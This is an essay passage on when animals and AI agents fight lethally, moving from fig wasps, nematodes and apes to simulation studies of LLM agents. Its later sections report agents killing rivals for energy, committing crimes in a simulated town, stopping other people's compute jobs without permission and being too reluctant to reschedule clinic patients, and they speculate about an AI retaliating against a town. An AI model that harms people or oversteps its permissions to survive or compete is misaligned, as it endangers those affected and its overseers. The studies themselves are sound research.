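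Kinship also had no significant effect on deaths or injuries among males of *Anastatus disparis*, a wasp that grows inside moth eggs. The eggs lie in clusters, and males wait nearby for females to emerge. In *Male-male lethal combat in the quasi-gregarious parasitoid Anastatus disparis*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017) put four or ten males from one mother, two mothers or unrelated mothers together for 24 hours. However, the wasps came from a laboratory colony that may have been inbred, in which case even the "unrelated" males were fairly similar genetically.

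Liu and colleagues also varied the number of females. More males died when females were present, as expected if they were fighting for mates. But the share of males that died did not change significantly as the number of females rose from 4 to 20. Under the simple threshold, it should have fallen, because a loser that survived would have had more chances to mate. Liu and colleagues suggest that males may be unable to judge how many females there are, or that extra females are still worth fighting for because one male can mate with more than ten in a day.

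Relatedness may have a more complicated effect where males can tell kin from strangers. Killing a stranger can leave more mates for a male's relatives, but only if his rivals include both kin and strangers. Two mathematical models therefore predict the most killing at intermediate relatedness.

Sato, Egas and colleagues (2013), in *Male–male aggression peaks at intermediate relatedness in a social spider mite*, tested this prediction in 25 populations from Korea, southern Japan and Taiwan. The mites live in silk nests on grass, where males kill rivals and take over the females. Sato and colleagues kept males that were not brothers together in pairs for five days, about 30 pairs from each population, and recorded how often one died. They used winter cold as a proxy for relatedness, which they did not measure directly, because harsh winters kill most males and leave some surviving females to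 mate with their own sons. Killing was most common where winters were moderately harsh, and males there also had the longest front legs, which they use as weapons. The pattern matches the prediction, but the populations may differ in other ways related to climate, and nobody has shown that this species recognises kin.

Horned aphids fight for much less. These insects suck sap from bamboo leaves, and taking over another aphid's feeding site saves between 20 minutes and several hours of work. The attacker butts the feeding aphid with its head, and the duel lasts about three minutes. Nobody has seen either aphid get hurt. The threshold predicts this restraint, because V is a few hours of feeding and F is most of a lifetime.

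Uematsu, Yang and Foster (2025), in *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids*, watched 111 duels in Taiwan and tested the genes of 75 pairs. The two aphids were clones in 56% of these pairs. Relatedness affected neither the length of a duel nor its outcome, but the older aphid won 83% of the duels between aphids of different ages. The researchers suggest that the duel is a way to find out, with little loss to either aphid, which one would make better use of the site. A young aphid that gives way to an older clone loses some time, but its genes may gain overall. If this is right, the butting is closer to cooperation than to conflict. The evidence would also fit a simpler rule, under which small aphids give way to large ones whether or not they are related.

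### Worms that kill without a prize in sight

*Steinernema longicaudum* is a tiny roundworm that breeds inside insects. Its young enter a living insect and release bacteria that kill it, then mature and mate inside the carcass. A male fights by coiling his tail around a rival and pressing his hard mating spikes against him, often paralysing or killing him. The males that invade the insect usually have few rivals and much to gain by killing one, because a single carcass can produce up to 300,000 worms. Males of later generations grow up among many rivals, often including their own brothers, so they gain little by killing one.

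Zenner, O'Callaghan and Griffin (2014), in *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway*, compared the two kinds of male. They raised each male alone in a drop of insect blood, then put two of the same kind together and checked them after 24 hours. At least one male had died in 58% of the 83 pairs of invaders and in 13% of the 96 pairs of the other kind. The conditions in the drops were the same, so the difference must have come from the worms' early lives. Growing up alone may have made the males more violent, but about 55% of the invading males also died in mixed groups of males and females that had developed together. Zenner and colleagues saw no sign that the males assessed each other before attacking.

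The effect of crowding was less clear. In infected caterpillars with fewer than 50 males, more than 20% of the males had died, while the share was smaller in caterpillars with more males. This would be expected if killing a single rival benefits a male less in a crowd. In the drops, however, crowding did not reduce the killing, perhaps because the males could not escape.

Unlike fig wasps, these worms killed less when they were among relatives. In *Higher relatedness mitigates mortality in a nematode with lethal male fighting*, Kapranas, Maher and Griffin (2015) put six males in each drop, drawn from one, two, three or six family lines. Deaths rose as the groups became less related, whereas Sato and colleagues found a peak at intermediate relatedness in mites. The effect was weaker inside insect hosts, and significant there only when paralysed worms were counted too. Kapranas and colleagues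 conclude that males recognise their kin, and that the benefit of sparing them outweighs the disadvantage of competing with them. This conflicts with the argument that purely local competition cancels the effect of kinship.

The worms also complicate the distinction between fighting for a resource and fighting from an aggressive motive. Kapranas, Zenner and colleagues (2020), in *Objective and subjective components of resource value in lethal fights*, put two males together with a virgin female, a mated female or no female. Within half an hour, 74% of the pairs with a virgin female had fought, compared with 44% of those with a mated female and 43% of those with none. The presence of a virgin female clearly made early fighting more likely. After a day, though, at least one male was dead or paralysed in 97% of all pairs, with no significant difference between the three groups.

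A male that keeps attacking after the experimenter has removed the female passes the test for an aggressive motive. But in a fresh carcass a female may turn up later, and a male that has already killed his rivals will have her to himself. Competition for females can therefore explain why invading males evolved a readiness to kill even when no female is nearby. Males of later generations have much less to gain by killing, and they seldom do it even in the same drop of blood.

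## Chimpanzee raids and what anger adds to a fight

Nobody knows whether a roundworm feels anything when it kills, but chimpanzees are clearly agitated when they fight. In *Killer species*, the primatologist Richard Wrangham (2004) describes close-range encounters between communities with similar numbers of males. The chimpanzees charge through the undergrowth with their hair on end, and the screaming can last 45 minutes. Sometimes several males catch a rival and kill him, or injure him so badly that he dies within weeks. Chimpanzees are therefore a good species for studying whether strong emotion causes lethal conflict or only accompanies it.

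### Who kills whom

*Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) pooled five decades of records from 18 communities of chimpanzees and four of bonobos, the chimpanzee's closest relative. The chimpanzee records contained 152 killings. Observers saw 58 of them, inferred 41 from evidence such as bodies with bite wounds, and suspected the other 53. The bonobo records contained one suspected killing.

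Sixty-two of the 99 victims, excluding suspected cases, came from a different community than their killers. That share is high given that chimpanzees spend every day near members of their own community and seldom meet their neighbours. Males made up 92% of the attackers. In killings between communities where observers knew the numbers on each side, the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders eight to one. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* puts deaths from such attacks at 69 to 287 per 100,000 chimpanzees a year, similar to the rates in human societies that live by hunting, gathering or small-scale farming.

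Some anthropologists attribute the violence to people clearing forests, hunting chimpanzees and feeding them. If so, killing should be most common where researchers fed the animals, where the protected area is small and where people disturb the chimpanzees most. Wilson and colleagues compared these three measures with three others: the number of adult males, the population density, and whether the chimpanzees belonged to the eastern or western population. The best of their 16 statistical models used only the number of males and the density. The data supported it 6.8 times as strongly as the model that used the three measures of human impact. The highest rate of killing was at Ngogo in Uganda, a relatively undisturbed site where nobody had fed the chimpanzees. There were no killings at Bossou, the site people had altered most.

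The evidence against human disturbance as a cause of chimpanzee killings is stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative. Only density had a clear effect when the analysis left out Ngogo, and only the number of males had one when it included suspected killings. Human disturbance had no clear effect in any version of the analysis. ProSocial World's *chimpanzee violence explained* responds that chimpanzees adapt to a local history of habitat loss, crop raiding and poaching. A simple disturbance score could miss such a history, but this explanation would still need to account for why Ngogo had so much killing.

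Wilson and colleagues treat a high density of chimpanzees as a sign of plentiful food, so their results do not suggest that hunger drives chimpanzees to kill. Plentiful food supports more chimpanzees, and these may then meet more often and compete more intensely.

### What the killers at Ngogo gained

Between 1998 and 2008, the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 of their neighbours, 13 of them in an area to the northeast. In 2009 they took over part of that area, which enlarged their territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22%. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compared the three years before the expansion with the three years after. Births rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's chance of dying before age three fell from 41% to 8%. Fruit had not become more abundant within the territory. Males of the community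 did nearly all the killing and fathered all the infants, so they shared in the gain.

This compares one community before and after its expansion, so something else may have changed at the same time. The numbers are also small. Wood and colleagues estimate that infants' risk of death was 5.7 times as high before the expansion as after it, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 21.5 times. They point out that chimpanzees often kill their neighbours' infants, so some of the improvement may have come from having fewer dangerous neighbours (safety, in Hobbes's terms) rather than more food (goods).

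The Ngogo community later split, and its members killed former companions. University of Arizona's *Wild chimpanzees demonstrate rare instance of division and collective violence* reports that decades of friendly relations did not always prevent the killings. Genetic evidence suggests that chimpanzee communities split only about once in 500 years, so the case is unusual, but the killings are hard to explain as hatred of strangers.

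### Attacking when the odds are overwhelming

Wrangham argues that competition for resources is necessary for this kind of killing but not enough. Redtail monkeys in the same Ugandan forest also defend territories, but they only chase their neighbours. His explanation, the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, is that chimpanzees can sometimes kill at almost no risk. They travel in parties that change through the day, so a large party occasionally finds a neighbour alone. Several males hold the victim's hands and feet while others bite him, and the attackers seldom get even a scratch. The neighbours then have one fewer defender in future battles over territory.

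Chimpanzee raids fit the same threshold for fighting to the death that explained the fig wasps' fights. Even for a chimpanzee with years of breeding ahead, a 99% chance of winning justifies the risk if the prize is worth about 1% of its future breeding. A slightly better chance of a larger territory might be worth that much.

The best evidence for the hypothesis is an experiment in which researchers played the call of a single unfamiliar male chimpanzee from a loudspeaker. Parties with at least three males approached, while those with fewer retreated. Wolves show a similar pattern. In Denali National Park in Alaska, 90% of killings of wolves by other packs happened in winter, when a lone wolf was forty times as likely to meet a party of three or more as in summer. But winter also changes other things, such as how easily wolves find food, so the loudspeaker experiment is stronger evidence.

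Wrangham does not think the attackers calculate their odds. Natural selection could have made raiding exciting when the odds are good, and chimpanzees do seem to enjoy the excitement. People who raid may think of it as revenge or a rite of manhood. On this account, emotion moves a chimpanzee to attack, but when it feels that emotion depends on how many chimpanzees are on each side. If rage alone were enough, a lone male should charge when he hears a stranger.

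### Bonobos, which fight but do not raid

Bonobos are a problem for any account based only on competition. Like chimpanzees, they eat mainly fruit, and neighbouring communities compete for it, but researchers have never confirmed a deliberate killing. The difference doesn't seem to come from bonobos being gentler. *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees* (Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) followed 12 male bonobos in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 14 male chimpanzees in Tanzania, and found that aggressive incidents were 2.8 times as frequent among the bonobos. Incidents with physical contact were three times as frequent.

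Other comparisons give different results. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, studied 22 zoo groups and found no overall difference between the species, though rates varied widely between groups. They also cite a field study in which male chimpanzees had the higher rate of physical aggression. These results suggest that how often an ape fights is a poor predictor of whether it kills.

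Mouginot and colleagues suggest that male chimpanzees may quarrel less with each other than male bonobos do because their quarrels are more dangerous. The chimpanzees had allies in 13.2% of their aggressive acts, compared with 1.0% for the bonobos. In the Hawk–Dove game, an opponent that can call for help raises C, the harm from losing a fight, and the game predicts less escalation as C rises. Male chimpanzees also need one another to fight neighbouring groups, so injuring a companion weakens their own side.

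Wrangham attributes the lack of killing among bonobos to their living in more stable parties and rarely being alone. This probably explains part of it, but bonobos sometimes gang up. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* reports that females form coalitions, mostly against males of their own community, and can injure them severely.

In August 2024, two bonobo communities met at a fruiting vine at Kokolopori, where Mouginot and colleagues had also worked. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes how four females and a male from one community attacked Rose, a female from the other. She escaped, and observers later noticed wounds. Soon afterwards, a young female from the attackers' community was carrying Rose's 52-day-old infant. The young female's adolescent brother then took the infant, dragged it along the ground and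 dropped it. The siblings' mother later carried it and held it to her nipple, but it died the next day. Gareta García and colleagues think the death was probably a by-product of the attack. That night, the two communities slept near each other.

Rose's attackers outnumbered her five to one and had food to fight over, but they let her go. One incident cannot refute the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, but it suggests that attackers must have something to gain from killing, as well as little risk. Bonobos may gain less from a neighbour's death, since their communities often feed together, groom each other and share food. At Kokolopori, more than half of each community's range overlapped with the other's, so each had less land to gain by driving the other out.

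The contrast between chimpanzees and bonobos is also less sharp than it looks. Wilson and colleagues found that eastern chimpanzees killed at a clearly higher rate than bonobos, but the difference between western chimpanzees and bonobos was not statistically significant.

### Hunting and rage in the brain

Wrangham thinks that chimpanzee killings may often be proactive, or planned, and that most quarrels within a community are reactive, or angry. Experiments on cats show that a mammal's brain can produce these two styles of attack separately. In 1962, Marvin Wasman and John Flynn reported the effects of electrically stimulating the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, in cats. Stimulation near the middle made a cat hiss, raise its hair and claw at a rat, while stimulation further to the side made it stalk the rat quietly and bite its neck. Later work on mice has also linked hunting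 and fighting to partly different groups of brain cells.

So an animal capable of rage can kill without it. The cats are weaker evidence about raids, because stalking a rat is predation, and nobody has shown that a chimpanzee uses its hunting circuits to attack another chimpanzee. A raid seems to involve both stalking and rage. Males patrol the border, looking and listening carefully, sometimes from a tree, and become frenzied once they have found someone. If the frenzy starts only then, it cannot explain why they set out.

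### Anger as a commitment

Even if anger does not start a conflict, it may affect how the conflict goes. The economists Jack Hirshleifer, in a 1987 essay, and Robert Frank, in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, argued that anger makes threats believable. After an attack, retaliating may only add to the victim's losses, so someone who considers only future gains and losses would not do it. A rival who can predict this has no reason to take a threat to retaliate seriously. An angry person retaliates even at a loss, and a rival who knows that may not attack.

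Frank gives the example of a man with a $200 briefcase. If someone steals it, he can get it back and send the thief to jail by going to court, but he will lose $300 in earnings. A calm man accepts the loss of $200. An angry man goes to court and loses $300. Suppose that the angry man's reputation deters a share d of the thieves who would have robbed the calm one. His temper saves him money if

300(1 − d) < 200

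or, rearranged, if d is more than one third. He does worse than the calm man in every theft that actually happens, and can still come out ahead because fewer happen.

The argument works only if rivals know about the temper beforehand. Frank thought that people could often tell, because expressions of emotion are hard to fake, as Maynard Smith and Price suggested of musth in elephants. Anger can also backfire, turning a small theft into a long feud if both sides feel bound to retaliate. The argument shows how anger could be useful, but not that it evolved to deter rivals, and people also get angry when nobody is watching and there is nobody to deter.

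An AI system without anger might therefore start fewer pointless fights. If the town cut its power for an hour, the system would not want revenge, and it would give up a dispute once continuing was no longer worthwhile. But it might also be worse at deterring people. If residents knew that it never retaliated when doing so would leave it worse off, they could take its electricity a little at a time. A machine that cannot threaten the residents is easier for them to control, but an agent that expects attacks and cannot deter them has more reason to disable its opponents first, which is what Hobbes meant by diffidence.

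An AI could make believable threats without anger. It could retaliate by a fixed rule, much as *E. coli* does, provided that others could check the rule. An agent that deals with many rivals may also gain more than it loses by punishing one of them, because this discourages the rest. The residents do get angry, and a machine that could predict their anger would have a reason to leave them alone that it would not have if they were perfectly calm.

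### Why anyone joins a raid

A chimpanzee that joins a raid takes a risk, while one that stays at home may still share any territory the raid gains. Tooby and Cosmides (1988), in *The Evolution of War and its Cognitive Foundations*, asked how natural selection could favour joining. They concluded that if victory is certain, the risk of death falls at random and the survivors share the gains fairly, then within broad limits the number of deaths does not affect whether selection favours joining.

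The Living Fossils' *War. What is it good for?*, an essay by a former student of theirs, illustrates this with a lottery. Two teams of 100 people compete for $1,000, and each team has an even chance of winning. Before the draw, every player faces the same risk of elimination. Let p be the team's chance of winning, s each player's chance of surviving, K the prize and T the size of the team. About sT players survive to share the prize, so a player can expect

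p × s × K/(sT) = pK/T

A player wins $5 on average whether the risk of elimination is 1% or 50%, because each elimination leaves more for the others.

The lottery leaves out what is lost in a real death. Suppose each eliminated player also loses $100 that nobody else receives. At a 10% risk of elimination, this lowers the expected gain by $10, and the game is no longer worth playing. Tooby and Cosmides avoid this problem by measuring success in offspring and assuming the survivors take over the dead males' opportunities to mate. They also assume that males do little to raise the young and that no third group is waiting to attack the weakened winners. Their result may help explain why males evolved to be eager for raids they expect to win, even though dying is still a loss to the soldier.

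It also predicts panic, because once some members of a group can see that they in particular will die, the risk is no longer random and they have no reason to stay. Wrangham quotes an account of raiders in the Andaman Islands, east of India, who went home as soon as they met serious resistance or lost a man.

Groups still have to punish members who hang back, which takes effort that each member would rather leave to someone else. Tooby and Cosmides point out that a threat takes no effort as long as nobody tests it, so one person with a single bullet can order many unarmed people about. Someone with a large stake in the raid may therefore find it worthwhile to make the others do their share. Tooby and Cosmides suspect that keeping track of who has done their share takes a lot of intelligence, and that this is why so few species fight in large coalitions. Male elephant seals, for instance,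 could gang up on the male that monopolises the females, but they don't.

### Leaders who gain from fights that others bear

Raids can also happen when the gains are shared unfairly, if those who decide to fight are not the ones who suffer. Groups of banded mongooses fight their neighbours in battle lines. *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests* attributes at least 10% of adult deaths with a known cause to these fights. Rufus Johnstone and his colleagues found evidence that dominant females lead their groups into battle so that they can mate with males from the other group while their own males fight. In their version of the Hawk–Dove game, leaders start more fights when they get more of the benefit or face less of the danger, even if their followers end up worse off.

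Not all leaders behave like this. High-ranking spotted hyenas start many of their clan's fights and are usually at the front. In *Leaders of war*, Sankey, Hunt and colleagues simulated groups to find out when each kind of leader evolves. Each group had one leader, who decided whether the group played Hawk or Dove. When two Hawk groups met, the group that put in more total effort won, and the members who fought hardest were the most likely to die. Both the leaders' and the followers' effort could evolve.

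In fairly small groups that met often and exchanged few members, followers fought hard and leaders tended to hang back. In large groups with more migration, followers left the fighting to others and leaders did more of it. Leaders also chose Hawk more often when their followers were willing to fight. This link could have arisen only because fighting did little harm to those who fought, so Sankey and colleagues repeated the simulation with that harm held constant. Leaders were still less aggressive when followers held back.

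Reluctant followers can therefore restrain a leader who has little to lose. Human leaders have often coerced such followers into fighting, as when armies in the First World War tried soldiers for cowardice. An AI system that fought whenever its operators told it to would remove this restraint without coercion, and neither the system nor its operators would have to be angry with anyone.

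## AI agents competing for food in simulated worlds

Software can also learn to attack without being told to. In an early demonstration, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, put two agents in a small grid world called Gathering, where green squares stood for apples. An agent earned one point for each apple it collected, and the apple grew back after a set time. Each agent could also fire a beam. Two hits removed the rival from the game for a while, but neither agent gained or lost points for this, so the only reason to fire was to get more apples.

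### How the agents learned to shoot

The agents began with no knowledge of the game. Each was a small neural network that estimated how many apples each possible action would eventually bring. It usually took the action with the highest estimate, sometimes tried one at random, and then moved its estimate towards

r + γ × (the best estimate for the next moment)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received. The factor γ, normally 0.99, reduces an apple's value by 1% for each step of delay, so an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one. An action that earns nothing itself can still get a high estimate if apples tend to follow it, as they may after an agent removes its rival.

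After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often where apples were scarce and less where they were plentiful. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an agent can collect at most 20 apples in 100 steps. If 40 grow, both agents can collect at full speed, and neither gains by removing the other. If only ten grow, each gets about five, but an agent that removes its rival for all 100 steps gets all ten. If aiming takes 20 steps and loses it one apple, it still ends up with four more than it would have had by sharing. DeepMind (2017) similarly explained the shooting as a way for an agent to get time alone with the scarce apples. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards shot more, except where apples were very abundant.

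The agents also fired more when a hit removed the rival for longer. In the Hawk–Dove game, a greater loss from fighting makes contestants more cautious. But in Gathering, the time a loser spends out of the game is also time the winner has alone with the food, so a longer removal raises both the value of winning (V) and the loss from being hit (C). Shooting takes the shooter only a little time, which favours striking first.

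Leibo and colleagues then matched agents from peaceful settings against agents from violent ones and compared their scores. In most of the settings that posed a dilemma, shooting was better whatever the rival did, although both agents did worse if both shot than if neither did. An agent that shot a peaceful rival could take all the apples. Two shooters removed each other in turn, so each had some time alone, while a peaceful agent facing a shooter had no time alone. Leibo and colleagues call the incentive to shoot a peaceful rival greed and the incentive to shoot a violent one fear, and these correspond closely to Hobbes's gain and diffidence. Both terms refer to scores rather than emotions, since each network treated its rival as part of the surroundings and did not reason about its intentions.

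Larger networks shot more often than smaller ones, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, rather than because more capable agents are more aggressive. In a second game, two wolves earned more by catching their prey together. Larger networks cooperated more in this game because hunting together was the harder skill.

Gathering is good evidence that a trained agent can attack without an aggressive motive, since Leibo and colleagues gave no reward for harming or dominating the rival. However, they did give the agents a beam to shoot at each other. They also trained separate agents for each setting, so the comparison does not show whether an agent that learned to shoot during a shortage would stop once apples became plentiful.

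### Two agents without food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models already trained on a vast amount of human writing in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of a society that lives on sugar. The world is a grid of 30 by 30 squares. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay still and 150 to reproduce, and gains 50 when it finds food. It dies if it runs out of energy, but Masumori and Ikegami did not tell the agents to survive. An agent can give energy to a nearby agent, or kill that agent and take its energy.

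In the harshest trial, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, and killing the other at once would roughly double that. The instructions mentioned no risk to the attacker. Masumori and Ikegami tested eight models, all now several generations old. They also ran the trial with one added sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they ordered an agent to fetch treasure that lay beyond a strip of deadly poison.

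| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
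| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |

The sharing figures come from the version without the added sentence. In many of the trials, the two agents looked for food together until both died.

Five of the eight models never attacked, although they could have done so at no apparent risk. This is weak evidence against the idea that competition is enough to cause conflict, because nobody had given the agents the goal of staying alive, and an agent that does not value energy is not really competing for it.

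The agents that attacked gave hunger as their reason. One of them wrote to its victim, "I am forced to attack due to my low energy. No hard feelings." Masumori and Ikegami see such attacks as signs of a survival instinct that the models acquired from human writing.

The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials for each. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, and its true attack rate could plausibly be from 36% to nearly 100%. A model that did not attack in six trials might still attack up to 46% of the time.

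The instructions may also have encouraged the attacks. Masumori and Ikegami told each agent that it could "attack and kill" others to get their energy. Every turn, the agent had to describe its "thoughts and feelings" and fill in a form with a space for the name of an agent to attack. Milder wordings, such as "attack" alone, produced similar results, but every version presented attack as one of a few possible actions.

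The added sentence about a game changed neither the energy nor the rules, so an agent that responded only to those should have behaved the same way. But GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its original attacks therefore reflected a survival instinct rather than game-playing. GPT-4o may instead have attacked less because it associates the two descriptions with different kinds of story. With only six trials of each description, a gap this large would appear about 8% of the time even if the sentence made no difference.

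The poison test also casts doubt on the idea that one survival instinct explains the attacks. If it did, the models that killed to stay alive should also have refused to walk into poison. GPT-4o fits this prediction. Gemini 2.5 Pro does not, because it attacked in half of its trials but always obeyed the order to cross. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, yet it usually stayed out of the poison.

### Telling agents what makes them aggressive

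A more direct way to compare motive with circumstance is to tell the agents they have an aggressive disposition and see whether they act on it. In 2026, Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues did this in *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, using another version of Sugarscape in which all the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent had a number between −1 and 1 that represented its genes, and its offspring inherited the number with a small change. The researchers told the agents that the more two agents' numbers differed, the more aggressive they would be towards each other.

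The winner of a fight took all the loser's sugar, and the loser died. The agent with more sugar nearly always won, but the agents did not know this and could not see how much sugar their neighbours had.

Moroni and colleagues ran the simulation 135 times, with 50 agents at the start and up to 200 steps. Agents had another agent within reach 376,419 times and attacked 4,521 times, or 1.2%. Genetic difference had very little effect on whether they attacked. Agents that attacked differed genetically from their neighbours by 0.645 on average, compared with 0.606 for agents that did something else. The correlation between genetic difference and attacking was 0.024, so genetic difference explained less than 0.1% of the variance in attacks.

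Differences in sugar also had a small effect on how often agents attacked. They attacked on about 2.6% of occasions when they had at least 100 units more than their neighbour, 0.8% when they had slightly less, and 1.5% when they had at least 100 units less. Moroni and colleagues suggest that the agents estimated their neighbours' strength, perhaps from memories of earlier fights. They attribute the higher attack rate among agents with much less sugar to desperation, which would make it similar to the desperado effect in animals.

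At least part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that wealthy agents are more willing to attack. An agent with a lot of sugar will usually have more than its neighbour, so it would tend to attack poorer neighbours even if it considered only its own sugar and estimated nothing. An agent whose neighbour has 100 units more is also not necessarily starving.

Moroni and colleagues also worked out when an attack would have paid for an agent that knew everything. It pays if

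P(win) × S₂ − P(lose) × S₁ > z

where S₁ is the attacker's sugar, S₂ is the target's, and z is the most sugar on any free square in view. An agent with 30 units next to one with 20 is almost certain to win, so it should attack unless a square in view holds 20 or more. If the amounts were the other way round, it would almost certainly die. By this standard, an attack would have paid on 45.6% of occasions. Agents attacked on 1.41% of those and on 1.03% of the rest. They passed up nearly 99% of the profitable attacks, and 46% of the attacks they did make were mistakes.

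Moroni and colleagues conclude that their agents prioritize context over a stated disposition. The best evidence for this is that the number of agents in view had a correlation of 0.46 with attacks, about twenty times that of genetic difference, though an agent with nobody nearby cannot attack. Genetic difference explains only a small share of the variance in attacks, but this is weaker evidence against the stated disposition, because attacks were so rare that a factor could double their frequency and still explain little more than 0.1%. Whether an attack would have benefited the attacker explains only about 0.03%, no more than genetic difference does. Genetic difference may also matter more in a crowd. With six or more agents in view, attacks rose from 6.0% of decisions among the most similar agents to 12.3% among the most different, though the higher figure comes from only 219 decisions.

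A sentence about genes is a poor substitute for an aggressive motive because a model can give it little weight. GPT-4o-mini also never attacked in Masumori and Ikegami's trials, so another model might have responded more strongly to the sentence. The best-supported result is that agents sharing a limited supply of sugar left each other alone about 99 times in 100. Scarcity raised the share of decisions that were attacks from about 2–3% to 4–5%.

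### Selfish agents that strike first

Agents may also attack because of what they expect from each other. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a society of hunter-gatherers that began with eight agents, all running on GPT-5-mini. Each agent was instructed to have one of four characters: caring only about itself, about its family, about anyone who cared for others in return, or about everyone. An agent could rob another of health points or fight it. Fighting injured the rival but gave the attacker no immediate benefit.

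In four runs, Zhou and colleagues made food scarce. Killing was still rare, but selfish agents sometimes attacked one another before anyone had attacked them. In their written reasoning, they described other selfish agents as deadly competitors that would neither help nor share. Agents that cared about their families also attacked selfish agents without being attacked first. Agents that cared about everyone faced the same shortages but made no such attacks.

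These attacks fit Hobbes's account of diffidence. Each agent's character was visible to the others, so a selfish agent knew that its neighbour had no reason to spare it. Once food was short, selfishness was enough for an attack, even without a wish to hurt others. Attacking did not help the selfish agents much. They survived to the end of one of the four runs, while agents that repaid others' concern survived to the end of three.

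Four runs is a very small sample, and the instructions accounted for much of the agents' behavior. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the individual agents were acting out the characters they were given. A model told to play a selfish person in a famine may attack because attacking fits the role.

### One town, five populations

If competition were enough to cause conflict, different models should behave similarly under the same shortage. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, each with ten agents in roles such as engineer, scientist and conflict mediator. The agents had to earn energy to stay alive. The town's rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the software gave agents tools to punch and intimidate each other and to set fire to buildings. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture.

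The crime counts in Emergence AI's *Emergence World* come from one representative run. A follow-up, *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), gives the numbers of survivors.

| Model | Crimes | Agents left |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days |
| Mixture | 352 | 3 |

Crime and survival had no simple connection. The Gemini agents committed the most crimes and all survived. The GPT-5-mini agents committed hardly any and died because they failed to do the things that earned energy. All the towns had the same rules and the same need for energy, so the models themselves must account for much of the difference. However, an agent that makes no effort to earn energy is hardly competing for it. The crimes also included theft and property damage as well as violence.

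Agents running on Claude committed crimes in the mixed town, but there were none in the all-Claude town. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe behaviour from its peers to compete or survive. The Claude agents could also have been defending themselves, or copying the others without gaining anything from it. The company reports that repeated runs produced broadly similar results for each town, but it does not present them as causal claims about the models. Even so, observing a model only among copies of itself may not predict how it will treat others.

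### Shared supplies and shared budgets

Most resources that AI systems share today are more like a town's power line, which can overload, than a field of apples, and the systems may have no way to attack one another. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested groups of three or four agents sharing a supply that could serve only one or two at a time. In each round, every agent decided separately whether to ask for a unit. If too many asked, the supply overloaded, and each agent that had asked lost a point.

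Agents that asked at random, with a probability that matched the supply, would overload it in about 26% or 31% of rounds, depending on the size of the group. The larger language models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%, though the runs differed in other ways besides model size. Mori and Johnson think this happens because agents that reason alike from the same recent history tend to ask at the same moment. They call 27.3% of their agents "aggressive", but this only means that those agents asked often, so competition can cause a blackout without aggression.

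Some agents interfere with each other when they can. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave agents working for different people a shared resource too small to satisfy them all. In one setting, four to 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared one overnight budget for running AI models. In one example, four people's jobs needed 288 million tokens (the pieces of text a model produces), but the budget was 100 million. Any agent could stop or shrink any job, including other people's.

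Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models or the Chinese model Qwen3.8-max often did this to other people's jobs without permission, averaging 3.9 to 7.1 times a session. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59, and Claude Opus 5 never did it. These figures rely on a Claude model to classify whether the other agent had agreed, and nobody checked its classifications against human judgement. Paliskara and colleagues did the work partly through a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

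Stopping a rival's job to free up a shared budget is interference competition, but it may not be selfish. Agents usually completed more valuable work overall in sessions with such interference, so an agent may have been trying to use the budget well. Its owner's colleagues might still object to having their jobs stopped. Agents arranging group meals and trips also overrode each other's wishes in 65% to 77% of sessions, depending on the model. Coding agents with incompatible tasks have resorted to sabotage.

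In the budget setting, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent acting for everyone achieved 64%. Much of the teams' poor performance came from inaction, and interference was not the main cause. As teams of Sonnet 5 agents grew from four members to 16, the share that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

In a simulated clinic where patients competed for appointments, some agents were too reluctant to displace one patient for another. No appointments were free, so an agent could get an urgent patient seen in time only by moving a routine patient, whom it then had to rebook. When Opus 5 agents missed a patient's deadline, they had usually booked a later day instead of moving anyone.

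### Competing or imitating people

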